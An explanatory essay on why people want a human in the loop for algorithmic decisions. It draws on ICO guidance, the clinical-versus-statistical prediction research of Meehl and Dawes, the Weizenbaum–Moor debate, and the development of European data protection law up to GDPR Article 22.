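# Why people want a human in the loop for algorithmic decisions

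## What a human in the loop is, and three reasons to want one

A human in the loop is a person who makes, approves or can change an algorithm's decision in an individual case. Many people want one when a computer decides whether they get a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment, and European law gives them a right to one in some of these cases. Their reasons can differ. Better software would satisfy people who object because they expect the algorithm to get the answer wrong, but not those who think a person should decide even when the algorithm would get it right.

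### Where the person stands

The draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, defines an algorithm roughly as a set of instructions for completing a task or solving a problem. ADM stands for automated decision-making. Not every output of an algorithm is a decision about somebody. In an example from the ICO's companion page, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a business chooses to accept only certain payment cards, and its computer just applies that choice. But a lettings platform that blocks a lease after weighing someone's past tenancies, landlord ratings and payment record has produced a judgement about that person, who is the decision subject.

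People can take part in an algorithmic decision at four points. They can make the decision themselves with a machine's advice. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) describes a bank employee who grants or refuses credit after reading an AI system's assessment of the customer. They can also approve each output before it takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. They can supervise the system and step in, like a driver who can overrule the route a car picks around traffic. Or they can review a decision after a complaint. In another ICO example, a bank's system uses spending habits and repayment history to decide whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome.

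Approving a decision is easy to confuse with supervising it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system needs the person's approval, nothing happens, and the person is a "gate". If the person can only veto, the decision goes through, and the person is a "switch". One driver can be both, confirming each lane change but only watching over the route.

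Baum and Laux would reserve "in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "on the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a particular decision, which includes both. This broader definition suits a question about what people want, because someone who asks for a human may mean any of the four arrangements. It excludes a manager who only checks a system's overall performance, whom *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places "over the loop". That manager may improve the system for later applicants but has no part in the case of an applicant who was just refused.

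A person can also be present and make no difference. In a recruitment example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but someone rejects another candidate with a click because an automated process gave a low score. The ICO would not call that click meaningful involvement. It asks for someone who has the authority to change the outcome, understands the system's limits and takes the relevant data into account. Staff may lack the time, context or skills to do this. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses that problem alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A decision is therefore solely automated if no person has a real influence on the outcome, even if a person clicks the button.

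In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which comes afterwards at the request of the person the decision is about. The bank's credit-limit decision is still solely automated even though a customer can get a person to review it afterwards.

### Too many mistakes

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require a human. Some of these roles serve people other than the person the decision is about, for example by protecting the jobs of doctors or lawyers. Most of the rest fall under three reasons for wanting a human in the loop.

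The error-rate explanation is that people want a human because they think machines make too many mistakes. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, opens with a person who badly needs a car and applies for a loan. The bank lets the applicant choose whether an employee or an algorithm makes the decision. If only errors matter, the applicant should pick whichever makes fewer. Bambauer and Risch add that the algorithm has to be compared with real employees, who can also be biased and opaque, not with an ideal judge.

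Even a right to be heard can be justified by accuracy. Crootof and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court has said the function of legal process is to "minimize the risk of erroneous decisions". On that view, a hearing is a way to get facts right, and one could drop it if something else got them right more often. But people's demand for a human depends on what they believe about accuracy. An applicant who wrongly thinks the algorithm is the worse judge will ask for a human until somebody corrects the belief. Psychologists also describe algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Where this aversion persists among people who know the error rates, it is hard to explain by beliefs about accuracy.

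### The wrong mistakes

According to the error-type explanation, people care which mistakes a machine makes, whom those mistakes affect and whether anyone can notice them, even if there are few. This explanation covers four different worries.

An algorithm can make mistakes in two directions. A false positive flags someone the system should not have flagged, and a false negative misses someone it should have. A fraud filter produces a false positive when it freezes an honest customer's account and a false negative when it lets a thief empty the account. The labels depend on what the system is looking for. Turning away a good loan applicant is a false positive if the lender's software searches for future defaulters, but a false negative if it searches for reliable borrowers. Readers therefore learn little from these terms unless they are also told what happened to the person. Reducing one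 kind of mistake typically increases the other. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a classifier that catches more cancers in photographs of skin will typically raise more false alarms over harmless spots. Someone might be content with automatic approvals and want a human only for refusals.

Algorithms also make mistakes that no person would make. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their number or severity. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, their mistakes cluster together, and they often admit when they are unsure. The language models of early 2025 could fail at calculus or propose that cabbages eat goats, about equally readily and with the same confidence. A credit-scoring formula does not fail in quite that way, but it presents a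 similar practical difficulty because our safeguards are mostly designed for human mistakes. Hospital staff, for example, count the instruments after an operation because they know that surgeons sometimes leave things behind. We have had far less time to learn where scoring models go wrong.

A third worry is that an automated process can repeat a mistake across many cases. A tired loan officer misjudges an afternoon's applications, but the ICO warns that out-of-date data in an automated process can quickly affect large numbers of people. The problem is worse when several organisations use the same model. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three run the same model on the same file, the chance is one in ten. Mistakes that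 fall on the same people because the decisions share a model or data are called correlated errors. Because of them, applying elsewhere protects people much less than it seems to, a point *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes in general form.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. In hiring, their main case, if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether firms share one ranking or use many, and one firm's runner-up may be the next firm's first choice. They accept that the result changes if every firm hires everyone who clears a fixed score. Lending looks closer to that case, since a bank can often make one more good loan, so the worry seems to me stronger for credit than for jobs.

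Finally, some mistakes go unnoticed. If the bank never offers a customer a higher limit, the customer may not know that a system considered it. The bank may not notice the mistake either, because when it refuses a good applicant, it never sees the repayments that would have proved the refusal wrong. Human review on request doesn't catch these mistakes, because nobody asks for it.

### Nobody on the other side

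The values explanation is that people want a human because a machine cannot weigh values, show respect or answer for what it does, even when its decision is correct.

People also want a human in the loop for moral judgement, a reason closely related to correcting errors. Judges sometimes depart from sentencing guidelines because the guidelines leave out some mitigating facts. Crootof and colleagues report the view that only people can tell what is fair in a case that the writers of a general rule did not foresee. They also describe conclusions that are statistically accurate given the data but reflect a bias that society rejects. Someone then has to decide whether to act on an accurate prediction, and making it more accurate does not settle that decision.

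Respect is harder to define. In its strong form, the argument is that a machine's decision on an important matter treats a person as an object, reducing them to what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow", and that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Another legal scholar, Tal Zarsky, calls this view "neo-Luddite". Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more acceptable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as listening, taking account of circumstances or letting the person contest the result. This form gives less reason to insist on a human, since a machine that did those things well would satisfy it.

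Much of this concerns procedural justice, which is how fair people think the way a decision is made is, apart from its outcome. A loan applicant who could put their side and was given reasons may accept a refusal as fair. Under the ICO's guidance, people can give their point of view and supply information that the organisation missed. That information might correct a mistake. Giving a point of view might matter even when it changes nothing, and it belongs to the values explanation only in that case.

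The last reason to want a human in the loop is responsibility. A physician who has the power, information, judgement and time to reject a program's recommendation can fairly be held responsible for the treatment. Software cannot lose a licence or apologise sincerely. But a human in the loop may also be there to take the blame for a system they could not control. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It does little for people who want somebody to answer for a decision.

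### Three lenders

Three hypothetical lenders assess the same 1,000 applicants, all of whom would repay a loan. Lender A's system wrongly refuses 100 with borderline files: uneven income, a late payment or two. Lender B's system also wrongly refuses 100, but these are obviously strong applicants with steady pay and clean records who share a harmless trait, such as a hyphen in the surname. Lender C's system always lends to people who would repay and never to people who would not, but customers cannot speak to a person at any stage.

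| Explanation | What should happen to the demand for a human | A compared with B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-rate | Falls as accuracy rises | Equal, at 10% wrongly refused | No demand |
| Error-type | Changes with the pattern of errors at a fixed rate | Stronger at B | No demand |
| Values | Survives at zero error | Need not differ | Demand remains |

B is worse than A on most of the counts above. No loan officer would turn those people down, every lender that bought the same software would refuse them again, and the pattern could go unnoticed until somebody sorted the refusals by surname. The two systems err in the same direction, since both refuse people who would have repaid. A human reviewer would also help more at B, because almost anyone who opened the file would see the mistake. At A, a careful person would hesitate over the files too, so a reviewer may do no better than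 the system. But B is probably easier to repair, and once engineers have removed the fault, the error-type explanation gives no further reason to want a reviewer there.

C is hard to use as evidence. People who still ask for a human at C may not believe that it makes no mistakes, in which case they want insurance against error, and their demand isn't evidence about values. The word "mistake" is also ambiguous. C is never wrong about who will repay, but a customer who thinks a bank should sometimes give a struggling family a second chance could still call one of its refusals wrong. Unless "mistake" means missing the stated target, here repayment, the values explanation becomes a claim about errors.

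All three explanations can be true at once, both across a population and for a single applicant. Demand for a human in the loop might fall as the system becomes more accurate, jump when people discover a strange pattern of refusals, and level off above zero however good the system gets. The reasons also favour different roles for the human. Someone who only wants fewer mistakes should accept whatever check catches the most, including a second machine. Catching silent mistakes takes a supervisor who looks at cases without waiting for a complaint. A customer of Lender C who wants a hearing could get one in a review after the decision, but the reviewer would have to listen properly while knowing that the decision was already correct.

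## Statistical prediction and the first objections to machine decisions, 1954–1986

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the file, may interview the person, and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, someone puts the facts into a fixed formula and accepts the result. This could be done without a computer, and in one study Meehl reviewed, the experts were compared with a clerk who used an equation.

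### Clinicians against formulas

That study, by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. The clerk predicted their first-term grades from their high-school rank and their score on an aptitude test. The university's counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had both numbers as well as further test results, an eight-page form and an interview. Sarbin correlated the predictions with the actual grades. A correlation of 0 means that predictions and grades are unrelated, and 1 means that they line up perfectly. The counsellors reached 0.35 for the men and 0.69 for the women, and the clerk reached 0.45 and 0.70. These differences were not statistically significant, so the counsellors' training and extra information gave them no measurable advantage.

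Meehl found between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly one judges relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Pollock reproduces this conclusion and Meehl's cautions in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Nearly all the studies predicted success in education or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a serious psychosis. Meehl often could not tell how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested their formula on the same people they had used to fit it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

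One of the older studies shows that a single accuracy figure can leave out a lot. The sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 1,000 parole cases from Illinois prisons with a formula that counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable to each prisoner. Its predictions of success on parole were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. If a parole board had kept in prison everyone the first psychiatrist expected to fail, 70% of them would have succeeded on parole. The comparison is rough, because the psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful and Burgess did not report how many cases they did. His 21 factors also included the nationality of the prisoner's father, which a prisoner could object to even if it made the prediction more accurate.

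In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface to the 1954 book, Meehl wrote that there were 136 studies and that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of them. So in about half of the studies or more, neither side was clearly better.

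These results weaken the error-rate explanation as a justification for wanting a human. They are weaker evidence about any particular bank or benefits office, whose software may be worse than a formula that researchers have tested. The studies also test people against formulas, whereas a human in the loop usually sees the formula's answer and decides whether to change it.

### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, but a person would see at once that the professor is now much less likely to go.

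The case for human review in this example depends on three features that few real exceptions share. Anyone can verify the broken leg, it will almost certainly keep the person from going to the cinema, and the formula has not already taken it into account. A counsellor's sense that a student "seems unmotivated" has neither of the first two features and may lack the third, since poor motivation has probably already lowered the grades the formula uses.

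For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Suppose it is right about 80 people out of 100, and one of its 20 mistakes is a true broken leg. A reviewer catches that case but also mistakes ten ordinary cases for exceptions, and overrules the formula in all eleven. The formula was right in roughly eight of those ten. The reviewer has corrected three mistakes and introduced eight, so accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

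Another study in Meehl's book tested something similar. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 college freshmen after interviewing them for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven of the counsellors were less accurate than a two-number formula, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction first still tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. Using the formula helped the weaker counsellors predict as well as the best ones, but the counsellors' judgment did not improve on the formula's predictions. Later researchers looked for this pattern among reviewers of modern software.

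The broken-leg case supports a limited role for a human in the loop. For example, a loan applicant might point out that the missed payments on file belong to somebody else with the same name. Checking that requires a person, or at least a way to submit the correction, but nobody has to weigh the whole application again.

In 1986 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn explained why people find it so hard to follow a formula without overriding it. He argued that people have to accept some error in order to make less of it. In a standard learning experiment, for example, a red or a green light comes on at random, red 70% of the time, and a player guesses which will be next. Someone who always says "red" is right 70% of the time and accepts being wrong the other 30%. Someone who tries to catch the green lights too, and says "green" in 30% of the rounds, is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the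 time. In Einhorn's view, clinicians resemble the second player because they try to explain every outcome, while statisticians treat some error as inevitable.

Einhorn regarded both approaches as gambles. Clinicians risk seeing patterns and control where there are none, while statisticians risk missing opportunities, because a player who always says "red" will never discover a pattern in the lights if there is one. A lender makes this gamble thousands of times, but an applicant faces it once and may hope to be the exception. Unless applicants know something about their own case that the formula leaves out, this hope gives them no reason to prefer the less accurate judge.

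### Knowing how to add

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas, which statisticians had not carefully tuned, predict better than people do. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. In a proper linear model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. In an improper one, the weights are set some other way, and may all be equal, follow someone's intuition, or even be random as long as each factor counts in the right direction.

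At the University of Oregon, Dawes compared ways of predicting how professors would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's judgements correlated with the later ratings at 0.19, though Dawes could calculate this for only 23 of the 111 students. A model with fitted weights for test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it. A model that weighted the same three measures equally reached 0.48. Equal weights did better because the best weights can't be estimated reliably from a small sample. According to Dawes, fitted weights beat equal ones only when there are at least 15 or 20 cases for each factor.

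Dawes also describes two applicants who illustrate how such a score works. One has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the standard admissions test, and an undergraduate grade average of 3.3. The other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be useless because a difference of 70 test points would outweigh any difference in grades, so the two measures first have to be put on the same scale. Dawes's studies used the mean and spread of each measure, but for two applicants it is enough to place each number within the range Dawes gives for serious candidates, which is 500 to 800 for the test and 3.0 to 4.0 for grades.

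| | First applicant | Second applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRE | (750 − 500) / 300 = 0.83 | (680 − 500) / 300 = 0.60 |
| Grades | (3.3 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.30 | (3.7 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.70 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.13 | 1.30 |

The second applicant wins, but if the test counted twice as much as grades, the first would win by 1.97 to 1.90. Dawes's finding that the exact weights hardly matter applies to whole groups. Even when two measures are unrelated, a score that doubles the first and a score that doubles the second correlate at 0.80, so they rank a large class of applicants in much the same way. They can still rank two people near the cut-off differently. A university can reasonably ignore that difference, but an applicant who lost a place because somebody chose one defensible set of weights over another may well want a reason.

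Dawes explained these results by arguing that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined tissue samples, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. The prediction depended on the doctors' observations but not on their final judgement, which is the stage at which a human in the loop normally acts.

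The result was similar in lending. Forty-three loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

### "Mere numbers"

Institutions mostly ignored this evidence. Dawes knew of four universities that used a linear model for admissions, and all four used it only for a first screening and left the final choice to people. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis, but gave it up because it made "obvious errors", even though no clinician was known to have beaten it. That reason fits the error-type explanation, because staff could see at a glance when the formula had misjudged a patient, but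 their own mistakes were harder to spot because they had seemed sensible at the time.

At a Renaissance fair in Los Angeles, Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. She called this "horribly unfair" and asked, "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" Dawes adds that many people think it dehumanising to make such an important choice without meeting the applicant.

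Dawes replies that the department could not tell what she was like, but that an interview would not have shown them either. A grade average records three and a half years of behaviour, and Dawes considers it conceited to think that half an hour of conversation reveals more. Dawes also argues that dehumanisation depends more on whether people are treated fairly than on whether they are treated face to face. Some of the worst doctors talk to their patients at length and grieve at their funerals, but never read a medical journal. When a committee makes an exception for someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score who might have shown an equal talent if anyone had looked.

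This answers the woman's question about accuracy well, but it answers the charge of unfairness less well. Someone can believe that interviews predict nothing and still think an institution owes applicants a hearing before it closes off a career. Dawes assumes that treating people well means selecting them as accurately as possible, which a supporter of the values explanation would deny. His point about hidden victims still holds, however. When a hearing changes the result, someone else loses a place, so a university that grants hearings has to grant them to everybody or explain why only some applicants get one.

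Sometimes people prefer a points system to human judgment on moral grounds. In 1970 Dawes suggested one for dividing cuts in fellowships among departments at Oregon, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had concluded that it could not ethically or politically make the cuts by intuition.

In 1986 Meehl listed reasons why colleagues still rejected his 1954 conclusion, and Pollock reproduces the list. One reason was the "dehumanizing flavor" of an equation, which seems to treat a person as an object. Meehl replied that charity depends on informed will, not warm feelings, and that it is unethical to charge a patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for a worse prediction. But most of the reasons concern the experts themselves, including their ignorance of statistics, fear of losing work and pride in their skill.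 The list explains little about why people subject to these decisions would want a human involved, since they have no professional status to protect.

### Tasks that no computer should have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to machine decisions for reasons that better predictions would not resolve. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was shocked when a psychiatrist proposed using such programs on patients. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argues that we ought not to give computers certain tasks even if they could do them. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, this argument rests on a distinction between deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things like emotion and compassion.

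In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of artificial intelligence, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns. In his book, he conceded that a computer might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

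Weizenbaum's second argument in his reply to McCarthy was that treatment by machine could harm people. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a computer therapist if it cured its patients. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the cure does. He argued that surgeons need some distance from a patient while they cut, but that many end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as an object. He thought patients must never be encouraged to see people this way, and feared that computer therapy would have that effect. The damage would also spread beyond the patients. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, the book says that computers had reinforced older pressures towards "an ever more mechanistic image" of human beings.

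The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, disagreed. He held that a computer's competence at a given kind of decision is an empirical question, and that in 1979 nobody knew how competent computers would become. The evidence needed depends on the decision. A long record of results is enough for betting on horses, where the standard is clear because the horse wins or loses. Grading essays and choosing treatments have less clear standards because experts disagree about what is correct, so people must also examine the computer's reasons. Moor's example was MYCIN, a medical program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

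Moor argued, against Weizenbaum, that an outsider isn't necessarily incompetent. A visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at treating infections. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous. If it means the computer's internal workings, he saw no clear reason why they should matter as long as the decisions are good. If it means the reasons the computer can give, those might be excellent, and a computer judge might even support its rulings with a superb theory of justice.

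Moor also rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He imagined computers that drive cars far more safely than people do, with accidents rising sharply whenever a passenger takes over. In that case, he argued, there would be a strong moral case for removing the passenger's control. The example is a version of the broken-leg problem in which lives are at stake. Moor concluded, as Meehl's evidence suggests, that a human in the loop is dangerous if overrides do more harm than good.

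Moor argued that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, because we use those to judge everything else. He thought this one exception would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values. He also insisted that people stay responsible for what computers decide, because one cannot sue a computer. He said those who use one must keep asking what shows that it is competent and why it serves our values better than a person would. Otherwise a company can announce that "the computer" has decided to lay off a fifth of its staff, when the computer has only listed the employees with the least seniority.

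### What would change their minds

For most decisions, Moor was open to evidence for or against using a computer. A poor record, bad reasons or harmful side effects would count against a computer judge, and doing well on all three would count in its favour. Reasons are weaker evidence than the record, because a program, like a person, can give a good justification for a decision it reached in some other way. Moor partly allowed for this by counting inspection of the program as further evidence.

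Moor would not let computers decide our basic values, whatever the evidence, and this part of the position has a different weakness. *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a later reply, objects that we cannot keep values out of a computer's decisions, because values are part of how it decides. One of Dawes's own examples supports this. In the 1970s Denver was arguing over which bullets its police should use. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered, and their answers came down to stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each count. The policymakers could not agree on how much each should weigh, so the researchers weighted all three equally, and the city council accepted the bullet with the best score. This was the division of labour Moor wanted, since people chose the goals and left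 the rest to experts and arithmetic. But equal weights are also a ranking of values, and the researchers used them because the policymakers could not agree on another. Every lending system contains a similar choice about how many reliable applicants a bank may turn away to avoid one default. If such choices count as ranking our values, Moor's exception covers far more decisions than Moor thought.

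Evidence could test some of Weizenbaum's objections more easily than others. A high cure rate would not answer his objection to computer therapy, because he denied that a patient who had come to feel like an object was cured in any reasonable sense. But he also predicted that patients would come to feel that way, and researchers could test this by following people treated by a program. If these people saw themselves no differently from a therapist's patients, Weizenbaum would lose one of his main reasons for the ban. The effect on a whole culture would be much harder to measure. Moor could treat both effects as possible bad consequences to weigh against the benefits.

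Such evidence cannot settle the argument about judges. Suppose a computer's sentences were as good as those of the best human judges by every available test, and defendants felt no worse for having received them. Moor would probably let the computer serve as a judge. Weizenbaum had already granted that its decisions might be correct and still objected to where they came from, so only a philosophical argument about whether a judge may have no share in human life could settle the matter.

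## How European law came to grant a right to human intervention, 1978–2018

While Weizenbaum and Moor were arguing about whether a computer could ever be a judge, the French parliament restricted how judges could use a computer's output. Its data protection law of January 1978 is the earliest precursor of the European right to human intervention, and it set stricter limits for courts than for everyone else.

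### Courts and everyone else

The French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains the final text. Article 2 has two rules, both about decisions that involve an appraisal of human conduct. A court may not base such a decision on automated processing that yields a profile of the person or their personality. A government office or a private company may not use such processing as the sole basis of its decision. A company can therefore comply by having somebody weigh other things as well, but a court can't, because the law bars it from relying on the profile even though a judge always makes the decision.

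A French court that based a parole ruling on a computerised version of Burgess's 21-factor score would have broken this rule, even if the score predicted better than the judge. The values explanation can account for that, unlike the error-rate explanation. Some of those values appear in Article 1, which requires computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. But the law also provided for mistakes. Article 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind an automated result used against them. If someone disputed an entry in a file, the organisation that kept it usually had to prove the entry right.

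The rule about courts has been renumbered but is still in force. *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), which covers a French minister's answer of December 2019, calls it the main guarantee against fully algorithmic justice. It also objects that the error rate of a tool tested on European court rulings never fell below 20%, which is too high even for a decision aid. Better software could meet that objection, but the rule would still apply to software that made no mistakes.

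### Two fears in Brussels

Portugal passed a similar provision in 1991, and Spain did in 1992. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had already proposed one for all member states in its *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990). In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) quotes the reasons the Commission gave in that proposal and in a revised draft in 1992.

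In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions with extensive data profiles would judge people solely on their "data shadow", and that people would have no way to influence the result. This is mainly an argument about values, because a more accurate profile would still leave the person out of the decision. Bygrave, who later took up the phrase "data shadow", adds that such profiles are often misleading.

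The Commission warned in 1992 that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". This is automation bias, and it matters for two of the explanations of why people want a human in the loop, since mistakes go uncorrected and nobody really answers for the decision.

The proposed rule covered only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it addressed the first fear better than the second, in which an official is still involved but trusts the computer too much. The Commission tried to close this gap by explaining that data processing could aid a decision but "human judgment must have its place", and that a user who strictly applied the system's results would break the rule. For example, an employer could not reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised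 psychological test.

The 1992 draft also treated favourable and unfavourable decisions differently. A bank could let software approve loans by itself, but if the software scored an applicant badly, the bank had to protect that person's interests, for instance by withholding its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This fits the error-type explanation, since only wrong refusals get human review. The Commission also rejected a request from the European Parliament to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. It argued that a job-seeker's consent is not enough protection because the job-seeker and the employer are not on equal terms.

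### Article 15 and its house of cards

The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), known as the Data Protection Directive, required member states to pass their own laws along common lines. Article 15 required them to give everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Bygrave divides its wording into four conditions. There had to be a decision, it had to have legal effects or significantly affect the person, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and the data had to be used to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave compares the right to a house of cards because it did not apply if any one condition failed.

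Article 15 did not apply to a cash machine that refuses to pay out because the account is empty, since the machine does not evaluate anyone's character. It could apply to a system that refused credit after analysing somebody's payment history. The word "solely" was harder to interpret, because people write the programs and so no decision qualifies on the strictest reading. Bygrave took it to mean that no person actively exercises any real influence on the outcome, even if someone formally signs the decision. That reading extends the rule to decisions by some of the deferential officials the Commission worried about in 1992.

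Bygrave also suggested that being judged by a machine might itself be a significant effect, as an insult to a person's dignity, provided that many other people would find the complaint reasonable. In 1995 Bygrave and Berg had written that the interest in non-automated decisions rests ultimately on human dignity, not simply on the chance of machine error. This is almost purely a values explanation, but it is a scholarly interpretation. The Commission's own explanations concern participation and responsibility.

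The directive made an exception for contracts, letting a company decide automatically if it gave people what they had asked for or had suitable safeguards, such as a way for them to put their point of view. Bygrave objected that people who get what they ask for can still be wronged. A borrower may happily accept an automated offer without learning that the program ignored a detail that would have earned a larger loan on better terms. A job applicant may be hired on the strength of a psychometric test and still find the test demeaning, even if it was accurate.

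Countries implemented Article 15 in different ways. Belgium prohibited the decisions the article covered, while Norway, which follows much EU law without being a member, left it to each person to object. If an objection succeeded, the organisation only had to re-examine its criteria critically and could then keep them. Researchers at FIDIS, an EU research network on identity, looked for case law on Article 15 and found none.

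### Article 22, element by element

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced the directive in May 2018 and binds organisations directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The preamble explains the law's purpose in numbered paragraphs called recitals, which are not binding by themselves. Recital 71 concerns Article 22. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, finished its guidance on the article in 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed it (*Automated decision-making and profiling*).

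The GDPR does not define "decision". Under the old directive, Bygrave thought that a result counted as a decision if its maker was likely to act on it, even if the organisation called it advice. The EU's highest court has since ruled, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), that a credit agency's score can be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This element of the law mainly prevents organisations from escaping it by calling a decision something else, and it fits all three explanations equally well.

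**Based solely on automated processing.** According to the 2018 guidance, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Much as in the ICO's test, the person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators did not require this person to make decisions more accurate. A counsellor who predicted no better than Sarbin's clerk would pass, and so would a reviewer whose changes made the results worse, as long as they were competent in the regulators' sense. This element therefore fits the values explanation best, unless one assumes that people usually correct more mistakes than they introduce.

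The decision must have **a legal or similarly significant effect**. Losing a housing benefit is a legal effect. Recital 71 gives two examples of similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. In a hypothetical case from the regulators' guidance, a card company cuts a customer's credit limit because of how other people who live nearby and use the same shops have behaved. High stakes make both an error and a lack of respect more serious, so this condition gives little reason to favor one explanation over another. But the card example concerns a particular type of error, in which someone is penalized for what others did. The regulators add that the same kind of data might help people with no credit history get a loan.

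An organisation may make a solely automated decision in three cases: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The guidance gives the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post, who may have to let software make the first selection. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the respect argument. If judging people by machine treats them as objects, a large number of applications does not make it acceptable. Consent is a better answer to that argument, but the Commission had rejected it in 1992 for people in a weak bargaining position. Article 22 also has a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, which reflects a concern about whom bad decisions harm. Organisations may use such data in these decisions only with explicit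 consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with safeguards.

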